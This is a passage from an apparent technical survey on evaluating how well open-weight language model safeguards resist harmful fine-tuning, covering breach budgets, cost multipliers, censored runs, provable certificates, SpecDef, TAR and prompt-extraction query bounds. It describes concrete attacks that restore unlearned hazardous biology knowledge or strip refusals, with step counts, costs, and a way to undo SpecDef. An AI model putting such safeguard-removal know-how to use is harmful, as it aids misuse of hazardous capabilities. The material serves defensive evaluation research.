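Harmfulness sometimes drops as training continues. Dahlgren and Muhamed found temporary drops in the models they tested. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if an attack on an image classifier succeeds less often as the attacker's budget grows, the attack is usually faulty. Fine-tuning can also cause a real drop in harmfulness by ruining the model.

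Testers can usually find the cause of a drop from other measurements. If capability falls too, as it did with VAA on Qwen3, the attack is probably destroying the model. A jump in the training loss suggests that the learning rate is too high, and lowering it may remove the drop. If neither has happened, the drop may only be noise. Dahlgren and Muhamed used 100 questions per test, which gives a standard error of up to five percentage points, so small drops in their curves may be noise.

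The report should show the original curve, including its dips. A second line can show the highest harmfulness so far among checkpoints above the capability floor, since the attacker can keep any of them. But the highest of 21 noisy scores is likely to be too high, so testers should grade the chosen checkpoint again on new requests before reporting its score.

### Runs that end without a breach

The attacks on VAA-defended Zephyr never came close to a breach threshold of, say, 0.4. Each is a *censored run*, one that ended before a breach. The correct entry for its breach cost is "more than 3,375 steps", along with the attack and data used. Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether this defence would survive a longer attack.

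Testers need to be careful when combining results that include censored runs. Suppose three seeds give breach costs of 400, 700 and 900 steps, and two more reach 3,375 steps without a breach. Leaving out the censored runs gives an average of 667 steps, and counting them as 3,375 gives 1,750. Both figures are below the true average, which is unknown. The median is safe to report because it is 900 no matter when the two censored runs would have breached. Testers can also report a minimum for a cost multiplier. If the undefended model breaks by step 225 and the defended model survives 3,375 steps, the multiplier is above 15.

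Carlini and colleagues recommend checking whether an attack ran long enough by plotting its success against the number of iterations and then doubling that number. If success increases, the original attack was too short. For image classifiers, they also recommend plotting success against how much the attacker may change the image, and raising that limit until the attack succeeds every time. An attack with no limit should always succeed, so if it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack.

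The doubling check needs two changes for fine-tuning. First, the longer attack needs a new learning-rate schedule planned for twice the length. Harmfulness might level off at the end of a cosine run simply because the weights have almost stopped moving, so a flat end doesn't show that the attack has finished. In the runs described here, the learning rate was down to about 28% of its peak at step 2,292 and continued towards zero.

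Second, a curve can stay low and flat, then rise much later. Defence B in the example at the start barely changed for 5,000 steps but failed by step 50,000, so it would probably have passed a doubling check at 500. Zloczower and colleagues suggest that anchoring defences may work this way, by placing the model on a nearly flat stretch that the attacker must cross before harmful training becomes effective. One unsuccessful doubling is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard will last.

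A tester can keep doubling the number of steps until the safeguard breaks or the money runs out. Seven doublings would extend a 3,375-step attack to 432,000 steps. At the lower price used earlier, computing for all seven runs would cost about $320 for an 8-billion-parameter model. The tester should also enlarge the dataset where possible, because the last run would otherwise repeat the same 9,000 examples 384 times.

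## Summarising a curve and writing the report

Anyone comparing defences or deciding on a release will want a few numbers from each curve. Three summaries are in use.

- The *budget to breach* is C(h) at the breach threshold, the lowest cost of a successful attack.
- The *cost multiplier* divides that budget by the budget for the undefended reference.
- The *area under the curve* averages a score over the whole attack.

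Reinforcement learning researchers summarise learning curves in the same ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the time to threshold as the first measured step at which a score exceeds a chosen level, and recommends adding a safety condition. For example, it uses the first step at which service quality exceeds 0.85 while violations stay below 0.01. In a tamper test, the added condition is the capability floor.

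### Budget to breach and cost multiplier

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) published a table from which readers can calculate both of these numbers. It appears in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, a different paper from the one that defined the hitting time. The team fully fine-tuned public models that other researchers had made to unlearn hazardous biology, training each on 1,020 WMDP biology questions. Every 10 steps, they tested the model on 255 other questions. A run ended when accuracy passed 60%, when *perplexity* (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) doubled, or after 510 steps. They tried five learning rates, the highest 30 times the lowest, with three seeds each.

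| Model | Accuracy at release | Steps to 60%, slowest rate | Steps to 60%, most effective rate | Cost multiplier | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2% | 93 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 20 | 2 | 1.0 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | More than 510 | 30 | 3 | 1.6 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | More than 510 | 50 | 5 | 2.3 |
| TAR | 29.0% | More than 510 | 66 | 6.6 | 2.7 |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the multiplier, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, as an extra bit of key length does for a cipher. TAR's multiplier is 66 ÷ 10 = 6.6, and log2(6.6) is about 2.7.

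The attacker chooses the learning rate, so the budget to breach has to come from the rate that works best against each model. TAR failed after 66 steps on average at either of the two highest rates. At the slowest rate, its accuracy had moved only from 29.0% to 30.7% after 510 steps, and a tester who used only that rate could have truthfully reported that TAR "withstands 510 steps of fine-tuning".

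The multiplier would have misled this tester less. The undefended model also learns slowly at the lowest rate, taking 93 steps, so the tester could have reported only that TAR's multiplier was above 5.5. At the three rates in between, TAR took 3.3 to 4.2 times as many steps as the undefended model. Dividing by a reference partly corrects for a weak attack, so a multiplier is worth reporting even when the search was small.

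It has to appear beside the budget, though. Multiplying the $1.26 cost of the earlier fine-tuning attack by 6.6 gives about $8. A safeguard would need about 10 bits to raise that cost above $1,000.

Comparing attacks at one fixed budget causes similar errors. The BLUR benchmark ranked datasets by how much unlearned knowledge each restored, and concluded that data closer to the removed topic restores more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points out that BLUR scored each dataset after one epoch, so the ranking may reflect different amounts of training. Plotting recovery against training steps avoids this problem.

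### How far to trust the 6.6

The undefended model had already passed 60% at the first test, at step 10, so it crossed that threshold somewhere between steps 1 and 10. That uncertainty alone means TAR's multiplier could be anywhere from about 6 to 67. Testing at every step for the first 20 or so would have narrowed this range considerably with little extra work.

The choice of reference matters too. The TAR model is built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is slightly older than the model in the table. When Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately, their attacks took an average of 16 steps at the highest rate, which lowers TAR's multiplier to about 4, or 2 bits. This comparison is fairer, and it is also more precise because most of those runs evidently lasted past the first test. Allowing for the 10-step intervals between tests, the multiplier lies between about 3.5 and 8.7.

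Warmup can instead make a multiplier look too small. It lasted for the first 51 steps here, so by the earlier calculation, 10 steps amount to about one step at the full learning rate, and 66 steps to about 40.

Averages over three seeds are also imprecise. TAR's average was 66 steps at both of the highest rates, but the standard deviation was 5 steps at one and 25 at the other. Runs of 40, 70 and 90 steps, for example, would give a standard deviation of about 25. A conventional 95% interval for the average is 4 to 129 steps at the more variable rate and 52 to 81 at the other. A worst-case curve would use the shortest run, which took about 40 steps in that example. All the runs attacked the same released weights, so they show how much the attack varies but not how a second model trained with TAR would do. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026) similarly warns that its six attack settings per model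 share one set of trained weights and don't count as six replications.

Averages can also hide censored runs. At the second-lowest rate, GradDiff's entry is 223 steps with a standard deviation of 248. Those figures fit two runs that broke at around 80 steps and one that reached the 510-step limit without breaking, so the average is far from all three.

The accuracy scores are also noisy. With 255 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about three percentage points. A run ends the first time the score passes the threshold, so one score that is high by chance can end it early. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests counting a threshold as crossed only after, say, three consecutive measurements above it. Tamper testers could do the same, or grade the final model again on new questions.

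A multiplier also applies only to the kind of attack used to measure it. In a separate experiment, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned models on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers, until a classifier judged more than 60% of the model's answers harmful. The undefended model took 40 steps, TAR 46 and RepNoise 63. TAR's multiplier here is about 1.2, or 0.2 bits. RepNoise shows the effect of learning rate even more clearly than TAR did. At the lowest learning rate, fewer than 10% of the RepNoise model's answers were harmful after 2,597 steps.

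Better attacks can only lower a measured budget to breach, but they can raise the multiplier if they help more against the undefended model than against the defended one.

### Comparing models from the same starting accuracy

The undefended Llama had to gain 12 percentage points to reach 60%, while ELM had to gain 40. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that the different starting points could in theory distort the comparison, but note that all of these unlearned models reach the target anyway. Starting accuracy doesn't explain the ranking, because ELM started lowest of the four and reached 60% first, but it could still affect the size of the multipliers.

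The threshold is also higher than the undefended model's score at release. *Model Tampering Attacks* recorded about 70% for the original Llama-3-8B on its WMDP biology test, so the 48% here may partly reflect the question format. Some of the early training may only teach the model how to answer. Testers can separate the steps that undo the safeguard from later steps that teach the model something the undefended version didn't show either, by noting when the defended model regains the undefended model's starting accuracy.

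Many unlearning papers report a *relearning gap*, the accuracy after an attack minus the accuracy before it. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, show how this gap can mislead. Their method, MCU, changes the model along directions in which its activations normally vary little, because fine-tuning reverses changes in high-variance directions more easily. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on 80% of the facts it was meant to forget and tested it on the remaining 20%.

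On the cybersecurity questions, adding MCU to an existing method reduced the gap from 17.0 to 5.7 points, an improvement of 11.3. Accuracy before the attack was 25.9% with MCU and 20.2% without it, so about half of the improvement came from a higher starting accuracy. The other half came from lower accuracy after the attack (31.6% instead of 37.2%).

Xiao and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test. They saved a checkpoint after every epoch of unlearning, attacked each one, and compared pairs that had almost the same accuracy before the attack. In cybersecurity, both models started at about 24%, and the attack raised the one without MCU to 38.9% and the one with it to 32.6%. In biology, both started at about 23% and rose to 29.6% without MCU and 25.4% with it. MCU did help against this attack, and these differences are easier to interpret than the raw gaps. But they compare accuracy after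 a long attack, so they don't show how much more an attacker would have to spend.

Research on deleting personal data from models has long measured *relearn time*, the number of epochs an unlearned model needs to regain its old accuracy. *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an index that compares this time with that of a model retrained without the data. A value near 1 suggests successful deletion, and a much lower value suggests that information remains. Because the retrained model never had the knowledge, the index measures how far a safeguard is from perfect, whereas the cost multiplier measures how much it improves on having no safeguard. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) also compares unlearned models with a model that never saw the data, and finds that many of them relearn faster.

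Testers could report both, although retraining a large language model just for a reference is rarely affordable. Either comparison needs a capability check. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), one unlearned model recovered the deleted material within four or five epochs, but at that point its accuracy on everything it was supposed to keep was 0%.

### Area under the curve

Dahlgren and Muhamed designed TamperTest to reduce the whole attack to one number, the *tamper resistance integral*. At each tested step t they calculate

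TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t).

Safety is one minus accuracy on WMDP biology, and capability is average accuracy on three general tests. The integral is the average over an attack of T steps:

TRI = (1/T) × ∫ TRS(t) dt, for t from 0 to T.

The formula in the paper omits the division by T, but the scores must include it because they lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying at each step, instead of multiplying two separate averages, prevents a model from scoring well by being safe at one time and capable at another.

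They ran four 500-step fine-tuning attacks on 11 models. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini ranked first with a score of 0.358, and a TAR model ranked last with 0.145. Two other defended versions of Llama-3-8B scored 0.321 and 0.297, while undefended Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.316. Halving the batch size in the attack on the undefended model changed its score by 0.022, which is more than the difference between its score and that of either defended model, so the test doesn't show that those two defences help or hurt.

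*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* compares averaging a learning curve to fitting a horizontal line through it, which discards the curve's shape. Two invented models show what an average can hide. Both keep a general capability of 0.70 throughout, and the breach threshold is 60% on WMDP biology.

| Steps | WMDP accuracy, model C | WMDP accuracy, model D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
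| 100 | 25% | 30% |
| 200 | 25% | 40% |
| 300 | 25% | 40% |
| 400 | 65% | 40% |
| 500 | 65% | 45% |
| Average over the attack | 37% | 37% |
| Tamper resistance integral | 0.44 | 0.44 |

An attacker who stops at 300 steps gains nothing from Model C, but its resistance fails completely if the attacker continues to 400. Model D's resistance starts to weaken early, but the attack does not reach the threshold within 500 steps. Someone worried about casual misuse would prefer C, while someone worried about a determined attacker would prefer D. The models differ in their budget to breach, which is between 301 and 400 steps for C and more than 500 for D.

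The integral also depends heavily on what the model knew before the attack. If an undefended model has accuracy c on both hazardous and general questions, and the attack changes neither accuracy, its score is c(1 − c), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy, 0.21 at 70% and 0.16 at 80%. A model can therefore score lower simply because it is more accurate on both kinds of question. This may partly explain why the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 (0.334) outscored the 4-billion-parameter version (0.284).

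The scores of very weak models are also hard to interpret. A model that guessed on every four-option question would score 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, nearly the same as the smallest Llama in the test (0.194). The TAR model's average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It must often have failed to pick an option, as Hossain and colleagues also found. The model correctly ranks last on the integral, but it does so because its general abilities were damaged (its average capability was 0.144), so its score is little help in estimating how fast an attacker could restore the hazardous knowledge.

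The area under the curve depends on the chosen length of the attack and the spacing of the tests. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* tests models after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 25 updates, divides the area by 25, and publishes each test's weight. The last two tests get 40% and 30%, so the average mostly describes the later part of the attack. The paper also reports each threshold time as the first test at which the model reached the threshold, and marks any threshold not reached as censored at 25 updates. The area is a useful addition to the budget to breach when testers report it this way and also attack the undefended version of the same model for comparison.

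### Are these numbers falsely precise?

A sceptic could say that "a multiplier of 6.6, or 2.7 bits" is more precise than three seeds and a 10-step testing interval can support. Readers may also repeat the number without its conditions.

The evidence doesn't justify reporting decimals. For TAR, "a few times the cost of attacking the undefended model" is about as precise as a summary can be. Close rankings call for the same caution. RepNoise broke after 30 steps and NPO, another unlearning method, after 40, a difference of one testing interval.

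Dropping the numbers would be worse, though, because "tamper-resistant" could describe a safeguard that doubles the attacker's cost or one that multiplies it by a million, while a range of 3.5 to 8.7 excludes both. Most decisions about a model depend on factors of ten or more, so a rough multiplier is enough to make them. Testers can round to whole bits, print the range beside the estimate, and decline to rank defences whose ranges overlap.

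The more serious problem is that an interval covers only chance variation in the attacks that somebody ran. Cipher ratings have the same limit but are still useful, because readers know which attack each rating refers to. The report should therefore list the attacks alongside the number.

### A one-page report

The template below puts the conditions and the result on one page. The right-hand column applies it to the relearning attack on TAR, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference.

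| Field | What to write | Example: TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Tester and date | Who ran the attacks, whether they designed the defence, and when | Rosati and colleagues, who did not design TAR; February 2026 |
| Claim under test | Threshold, capability floor and budget, all fixed in advance | Accuracy on held-out WMDP biology questions stays at or below 60% for 510 steps, unless perplexity doubles |
| Attacker | Access, data and skill | Full access to the weights; 1,020 public questions; able to run standard fine-tuning |
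| Units | The main unit and how to convert it | Steps of six questions each; 66 steps use about 400 different questions |
| Attacks tried | Every class, including failures, and the main omissions | Full fine-tuning with the usual training algorithm (AdamW) and three others, and fine-tuning after rescaling the weights; no prompts or edits to activations |
| Search spent | Runs, settings and total cost | With AdamW, 15 runs (five learning rates, three seeds), about 2,540 steps in all |
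| Curve with intervals | Harmfulness and capability at each budget, with every run shown | 29% at release; above 60% after 66 steps on average (95% interval 52 to 81 at the steadier rate); fastest run about 40 |
| Reference | Undefended model, its breach cost and the multiplier | 16 steps; multiplier about 4 (range 3.5 to 8.7), or 2 bits |
| Censored runs | How many, where they stopped and at what score | 3 of 15, all at the slowest rate, stopped at 510 steps with 31% accuracy |
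| Strongest wording | One sentence that the other fields support | See below |

The search took about 38 times as many steps as an average successful run, and 60% of the search went on the lowest learning rate, which never worked. Later attackers can skip the search and run only 66 steps.

The field for the tester matters because, as Hossain and colleagues note, outside tests have found much less resistance than designers report. The date matters because a better attack can suddenly make the budget out of date, as happened to HAWK. When that happens, whoever maintains the report should add the new attack and keep the old entry, so readers can see how fast the estimate is falling.

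For TAR, the evidence supports this sentence: "In February 2026, outside testers raised this model's accuracy on held-out WMDP biology questions from 29% to above 60% with about 66 steps of fine-tuning, roughly four times as many as its undefended base model needed." It does not support "TAR withstands 510 steps", although three of the runs lasted that long. It also does not support any claim about practical help with making a weapon.

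A defence that survives every run needs equally careful wording. Zloczower and colleagues' results for VAA on Zephyr would support this summary: "Harmfulness stayed below 0.07 in three fine-tuning runs of 3,375 steps on 9,000 examples, one run at each of three learning rates. The released model scored 0.425 on general questions, against 0.664 for the undefended version." The second sentence is necessary because, without it, a reader could mistake a badly weakened model for a well-protected one.

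## What can be proved about an attacker's minimum cost

Every successful attack puts an upper bound on the attacker's minimum cost. Casper and colleagues found that attackers can undo current safeguards within dozens of steps, so the minimum cost for those models is at most dozens of steps. A failed attack gives no lower bound. If 1,000 attacks of 10,000 steps each all fail, an untried attack might still succeed in 20. Failures can make it less likely that a low-cost attack exists, but proving a lower bound requires covering every procedure the attacker could use, including those nobody has thought of.

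In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance*, Rosati and colleagues call a proved lower bound on an attacker's cost a *certificate*. An *attack-relative* certificate applies to one fully specified procedure, including the training algorithm and the learning rate. A *robust* certificate applies to the fastest procedure in a family. A certificate of one training step is worthless because any model that is harmless at release takes at least one step to corrupt.

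### Immunization conditions

Researchers had to define what a defence should achieve before they could prove anything. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) calls a model immunized if it meets four conditions. It must resist harmful training, stay useful on harmless tasks, and resist training on harmful data that the defender never used. Ideally, people can still fine-tune it for harmless purposes in about the usual number of steps.

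Resistance can be strong or weak. Let f(t) be the model's harmfulness after t steps of harmful training, and φ the highest harmfulness the defender accepts.

- *Strong resistance* means that f(t) ≤ φ for every t, however long the attacker trains.
- *Weak resistance* means that f(t) ≤ φ up to some number of steps, which the defender tries to push beyond the attacker's budget.

No model can have strong resistance against an attacker who can afford to train a new one from scratch, so the 2024 paper assumes that attackers can't afford to do this.

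Like the (t, q, ε)-security of ciphers, weak resistance has an explicit budget. But a cryptographic claim covers every attacker with that budget, while weak resistance covers only supervised fine-tuning. The 2024 paper leaves out reinforcement learning and direct editing of the weights. Its definition also has no counterpart to ε, the probability of success. If an attack works with one random seed in five, the definition doesn't specify whether the model is weakly resistant.

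A closer analogue would be a guarantee that no attacker with budget b has more than an ε chance of producing a model that exceeds the breach threshold and stays above the capability floor. In February 2026, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* said that no existing defence had a theoretical guarantee, and set out to provide one.

### Curvature and training speed

Fine-tuning lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights downhill. The *smoothness constant* L limits how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. If two settings of the weights are a distance d apart, their slopes differ by at most L × d. When L is large, a big update can overshoot the bottom of a valley and land higher on the other side, so the standard theory uses a learning rate of 1/L. In a simple bowl-shaped valley, a rate above 2/L takes the weights further from the bottom with every step.

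In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues start from two classical formulas for the number of steps k. D is the distance from the released weights to a solution. For ordinary gradient descent,

k = (L × D / ε)²,

where ε is how close to zero the slope must get. The second formula is for Nesterov's method, which adds momentum and is the best possible for bowl-shaped losses if the algorithm can only measure slopes:

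k = √(2 × L × D² / ε) − 1,

where ε is now the loss still to be removed. Making L 100 times larger multiplies the first figure by 10,000 and the second by about 10.

A defender could also try to increase D, or trap the attacker in a valley where the loss is high. Rosati and colleagues argue that neither works well, which leaves L as the defender's remaining option. A pretrained model usually starts close to good solutions for new tasks, and bad valleys are rare, hard to find and possible to escape.

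### Steps that suffice and steps that are necessary

Rosati and colleagues' proofs show that the algorithm is certain to reach its target within the k steps given by each formula, but it may get there much sooner. The formulas therefore don't establish a minimum, although the paper presents both as the number of steps needed and its appendix calls them lower bounds.

The difference can be large. For the loss 50x², L is 100. If the attacker starts at x = 1 and wants a slope below 0.1, the first formula gives (100 × 1 / 0.1)², or a million steps, while gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/100 reaches the minimum in one step.

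A lower bound supports Nesterov's formula, since no method that uses only slopes can guarantee a substantially better rate for every bowl-shaped loss. But the bound concerns the hardest of these losses, and it doesn't show that fine-tuning a particular model involves one of them.

Other theoretical work has the same limitation. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the *condition number*, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. It counts a model as immunized if the model's features greatly raise this ratio for the harmful task without raising it for the permitted task. No model can meet both requirements if the two tasks' data vary most and least in exactly the same directions.

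Their formula limits how far the attacker can be from the solution after t steps, so it too gives a number of steps that suffices. Their theory also covers only linear models in which the attacker trains a final layer on fixed features. With the squared-error loss they analyse, the attacker can compute the best final layer using standard algebra, without any gradient steps.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure resistance by adding up the model's excess loss throughout relearning. They prove that this total lies between zero and the condition number times the initial excess loss. With a condition number of 1,000 and an initial excess loss of 2, the total could be anywhere from 0 to 2,000. Raising the condition number raises the upper limit but leaves the lower limit at zero.

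A lower bound can be proved for a fixed attack procedure. Suppose the loss is a bowl with a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and 1 in the other. The attacker starts equally far from the bottom in both directions and wants to reduce each distance by 90%, using plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate. A rate of 2/1,000 or more never reduces the distance in the steep direction. At any lower rate, the distance in the flat direction shrinks by less than 0.2% per step, so the attack needs at least 1,150 steps.

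This is an attack-relative certificate, and it fails when the attacker changes algorithm. Newton's method, which adjusts each move to the curvature in that direction, reaches the bottom of the same bowl in one step. The 2024 immunization paper suggested using Newton's method to test any defence whose guarantee assumes gradient descent.

### SpecDef

To raise L, Rosati and colleagues use the *singular values* of a model's weight matrices. A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any input. They prove that the greatest curvature of the loss is at least the product of five factors: the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix, two factors that come from the data and the rest of the network, and two that measure how well these parts line up. If the other four factors multiply to 0.01, raising the singular value to a million makes the greatest curvature at least 10,000.

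This is a lower bound on curvature, not on the attacker's cost. L is at least as large as the greatest curvature, so L must rise too. The classical formulas then show only that the number of steps known to be *sufficient* has increased.

The SpecDef defence multiplies the largest singular values in selected layers by a number α and adds a layer after each to cancel the effect. This raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. The main experiments changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers. Applying it to ten layers of the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model took less than 15 seconds.

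SpecDef is meant to make an attacker's training diverge at any learning rate large enough to change the model. The smallest such rate depends on numerical precision, and Rosati and colleagues find it by experiment, so this part of the argument is an observation about particular models and software.

At a high enough α, the defence worked well against ordinary fine-tuning. One test used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology, with α set to 10,000. Every run, across five learning rates, diverged almost immediately, and accuracy on the WMDP biology questions stayed around 20%. All the earlier defences in the same relearning test failed. Even with α at a billion, scores on general tests changed by no more than about one percentage point.

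A lower α could help the attacker. On gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate took 580 steps to pass the 60% target without SpecDef, but only 16 steps with SpecDef at an α of 1,000. The formulas suggest slower training, but they describe plain gradient descent and Nesterov's method. Attackers usually use adaptive algorithms, which can train the model faster on the steeper slopes as long as training does not diverge.

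The α required also depends on the attack. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the undefended Llama model on harmful questions and answers at the lowest learning rate, it passed 60% harmfulness after 293 steps. With α at 10,000, the runs ended after an average of 13 steps with harmfulness at 62%, although at least one had diverged. α had to reach a million before every run failed. Three training algorithms that use curvature also failed to get around SpecDef in the relearning test. Rosati and colleagues judge Muon, the most effective of the three, roughly comparable to their ordinary attacks. With α at 10,000, Muon reached an average accuracy of 50% at its lowest learning rate, though at least one run diverged. With α at 100,000, every run diverged.

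The abstract says that SpecDef can "provably and empirically slow" training when there is no adversary. Rosati and colleagues have proved that the released model's answers are unchanged and that its greatest curvature exceeds a chosen level, but not that an attacker needs any particular number of steps. They explain in their October paper that a proof that training makes steady progress gives an upper bound on the attack's length, whereas a certificate of minimum length has to bound the attacker's progress at every point of every permitted attack.

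### The price of undoing it

Rosati and colleagues also prove a negative result: an informed attacker can restore fast training at a cost linear in model size.

They measured this price on SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters whose refusals fine-tuning normally removes within ten steps. Applying SpecDef to every layer had already enlarged the model to 876 million parameters. To undo the defence, the attacker had to enlarge it again:

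| Defender's α | Size needed, relative to the defended model |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 4 times |
| 1 million | About 6 times |
| 10 million | About 10 times |

These multiples are rough. The paper's largest case has 4.99 billion parameters in total, less than six times as many as the defended model and about 14 times as many as the original. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. If ten steps were still enough, the attack would take 75 seconds instead of 27.

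The model size an attacker needs also grows slowly. Between the first row and the last, the defender made α 100 times larger, but the attacker's model had to be only 2.5 times larger. By comparison, giving a cipher 100 times as many possible keys makes a search through them take 100 times as long.

Even this is only an upper bound on what an attacker needs, because the theorem states how much enlargement is sufficient. Rosati and colleagues think attacks that take fewer resources are unlikely in general, but they acknowledge that SpecDef's changes aren't hidden, so an attacker might reverse them more directly.

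The SpecDef paper therefore distinguishes *safety*, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from *security* against a motivated attacker. SpecDef could stop a company from accidentally weakening a model's refusals while training it on customer records, but it would also prevent that training altogether. It therefore fails the immunization paper's optional condition that harmless fine-tuning should still work. SpecDef also raises an attacker's cost, which might deter people with little skill or computing power, but the paper says it would not stop a state.

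The negative result covers defences that slow training by raising curvature. Under the paper's assumptions, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit, so a more sophisticated version of SpecDef would have the same weakness. A defence that works differently might avoid this weakness, but it would need its own proof.

### Certificates based on missing information

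A model might seem hard to retrain if it no longer contains the harmful information. The October paper tests this idea using *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the mutual information between a model's internal representation and the correct answers is zero, nobody can use that representation to do better than guessing.

A certificate based only on the model's output containing no information about the correct answer can't guarantee that an attack takes more than one training step. Rosati and colleagues give a small counterexample. The input X is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is X, and the model outputs a × X. At release a is 0, so the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The loss is (a − 1)²/2, which has a slope of −1 at a = 0, so one step at a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1 and makes the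 model always right.

The information in a model's weights doesn't determine how fast the model trains. Rescaling the weights can change training speed without changing the model's answers or that information. Any certificate that treats the two versions alike has to hold for the faster one. In one comparison on BERT-tiny, a change that left every answer the same cut the training steps needed to recover an unlearned ability from 280 to 25. This was a single run, but one example is enough to establish the theoretical point. Removing information can still slow an attack in practice, according to the paper, but proving that it does requires further assumptions about how the attacker trains.

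### Cryptographic definitions for releasing weights

Another approach is to publish a transformed version of the model that people can run but can't easily copy or modify. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, define three security goals for such schemes, each as a game that the attacker tries to win:

- *Weight recovery*: given the released version, produce weights very close to the originals.
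- *Efficient inference*: produce the same outputs as the released version, using less computing than it needs.
- *Indistinguishability*: given two original models trained on the same data and a released version of one, tell which it came from.

Under assumptions about the attacker's running costs, a scheme that is secure in either of the last two games can be proved secure against weight recovery too. Under these assumptions, an attack that recovers the weights therefore also breaks the scheme in the other two games.

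They then tested TaylorMLP, which replaces some of the model's weights with the coefficients of a mathematical series. Its designers wanted to make unauthorised use up to eight times slower and claimed that fine-tuning the released version was infeasible. Yang and colleagues recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights in six models, counting a weight as recovered if the error was below 1%. Recovering the weights of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The computing cost at most $0.22.

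The definitions show how precise a claim about released weights can be, but they don't measure harmfulness. A scheme could keep the original weights secret even though the released version could still be trained to give harmful help. The definitions also require the attacker's chance of success to become "negligible" as a security parameter grows, but Yang and colleagues note that the model's size usually fixes that parameter. Stating the attacker's budget and probability of success would avoid this problem, as it does for DES.

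Cryptographers have methods for running a model without revealing its weights, with security proofs based on standard assumptions. Yang and colleagues say these methods are still orders of magnitude too slow for large language models. A model run this way would also be quite different from an open-weight model, since users could no longer freely inspect and modify its weights.

### A proved bound for prompt attacks

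Proofs are easier when the attacker can learn about the model only by asking it questions. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) treats an attack as an attempt to learn a secret, such as a developer's hidden instructions to the model. Each reply leaks a limited amount of information about the secret. If the attacker needs 90 bits and gets half a bit per reply, no strategy can succeed with only a few questions.

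Their headline formula gives a minimum of log2(1/ε)/I queries for an attacker who wants an error rate of at most ε, where I is the number of bits leaked per query. This can't be right for a yes-or-no secret, because a single reply that plainly reveals the answer leaks one bit and leaves no error. For an error rate of one in a million, the formula would still give a minimum of 20 queries.

The paper's version for K equally likely secrets is safer:

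N ≥ [(1 − ε) × log2(K) − 1] / I.

The lower bound assumes that the replies are independent once the secret is fixed. With 2^100 possible secrets, a permitted error rate of 10% and half a bit leaked per reply, the attacker needs at least (0.9 × 100 − 1)/0.5 = 178 queries. This bound holds however the attacker analyses those replies and however much computing power they have.

Kaneko and Baldwin also ran prompt attacks on seven models. Attacks needed about 1,000 queries when the attacker saw only the answers, and about 100 when the attacker also saw the model's probabilities for possible words. Seeing the model's full written reasoning reduced this to a few dozen. For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, halving the leakage roughly doubled the number of queries needed.

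This is useful evidence for companies deciding how much to reveal through a paid service, but it doesn't confirm that the formula gives a lower bound. The target in the jailbreak tests was whether the attack succeeded, and the formula fails for yes-or-no targets. The estimation methods also tend to underestimate I, which makes the calculated minimum number of queries too high.

No similar bound covers arbitrary changes to a model's weights. The query bound works because the attacker learns about the model a little at a time, but someone who downloads the weights has all of them from the start. With unlimited computing power, they could try every possible modification without any queries. A lower bound would therefore have to be on the computation needed to find a harmful modification. For ciphers, such bounds rest on proofs that breaking the cipher would also solve a well-studied hard problem,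 and no such problem is available for safeguards. A bound on training steps wouldn't be enough, because attacks like those of Kuo and colleagues involve no training.

A bound on the data an attacker must supply may be more realistic, and the 2024 immunization paper recommended looking for one. If a model lacks a piece of knowledge, the attacker has to get it from somewhere else. The defender would first have to prove that the knowledge is missing, which is harder than showing that the developer removed certain documents, because the model may have learned most of what the harmful task requires from harmless training data. Even a valid bound would be of little use if the missing material were easy to find, for example in a library book.

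## Testing the claims made for defences added after pretraining

No deployed language model has a proven minimum attack cost, so a claim of tamper resistance is only as reliable as the attacks used to test it. Most such claims concern defences that developers add after *pretraining*, the long initial training on general text. Outside researchers have attacked two of these defences, TAR and RepNoise, in several studies. They have run only one kind of test on SEAM, and they appear to have run none on three defences from 2026.

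### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) mainly aims to stop attackers from recovering hazardous knowledge. Its designers first made Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn a subject, by pushing its activations on hazardous text towards random values. They then repeated this procedure 750 times:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
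2. Work out what change to the copy's weights would make it less certain about hazardous text.
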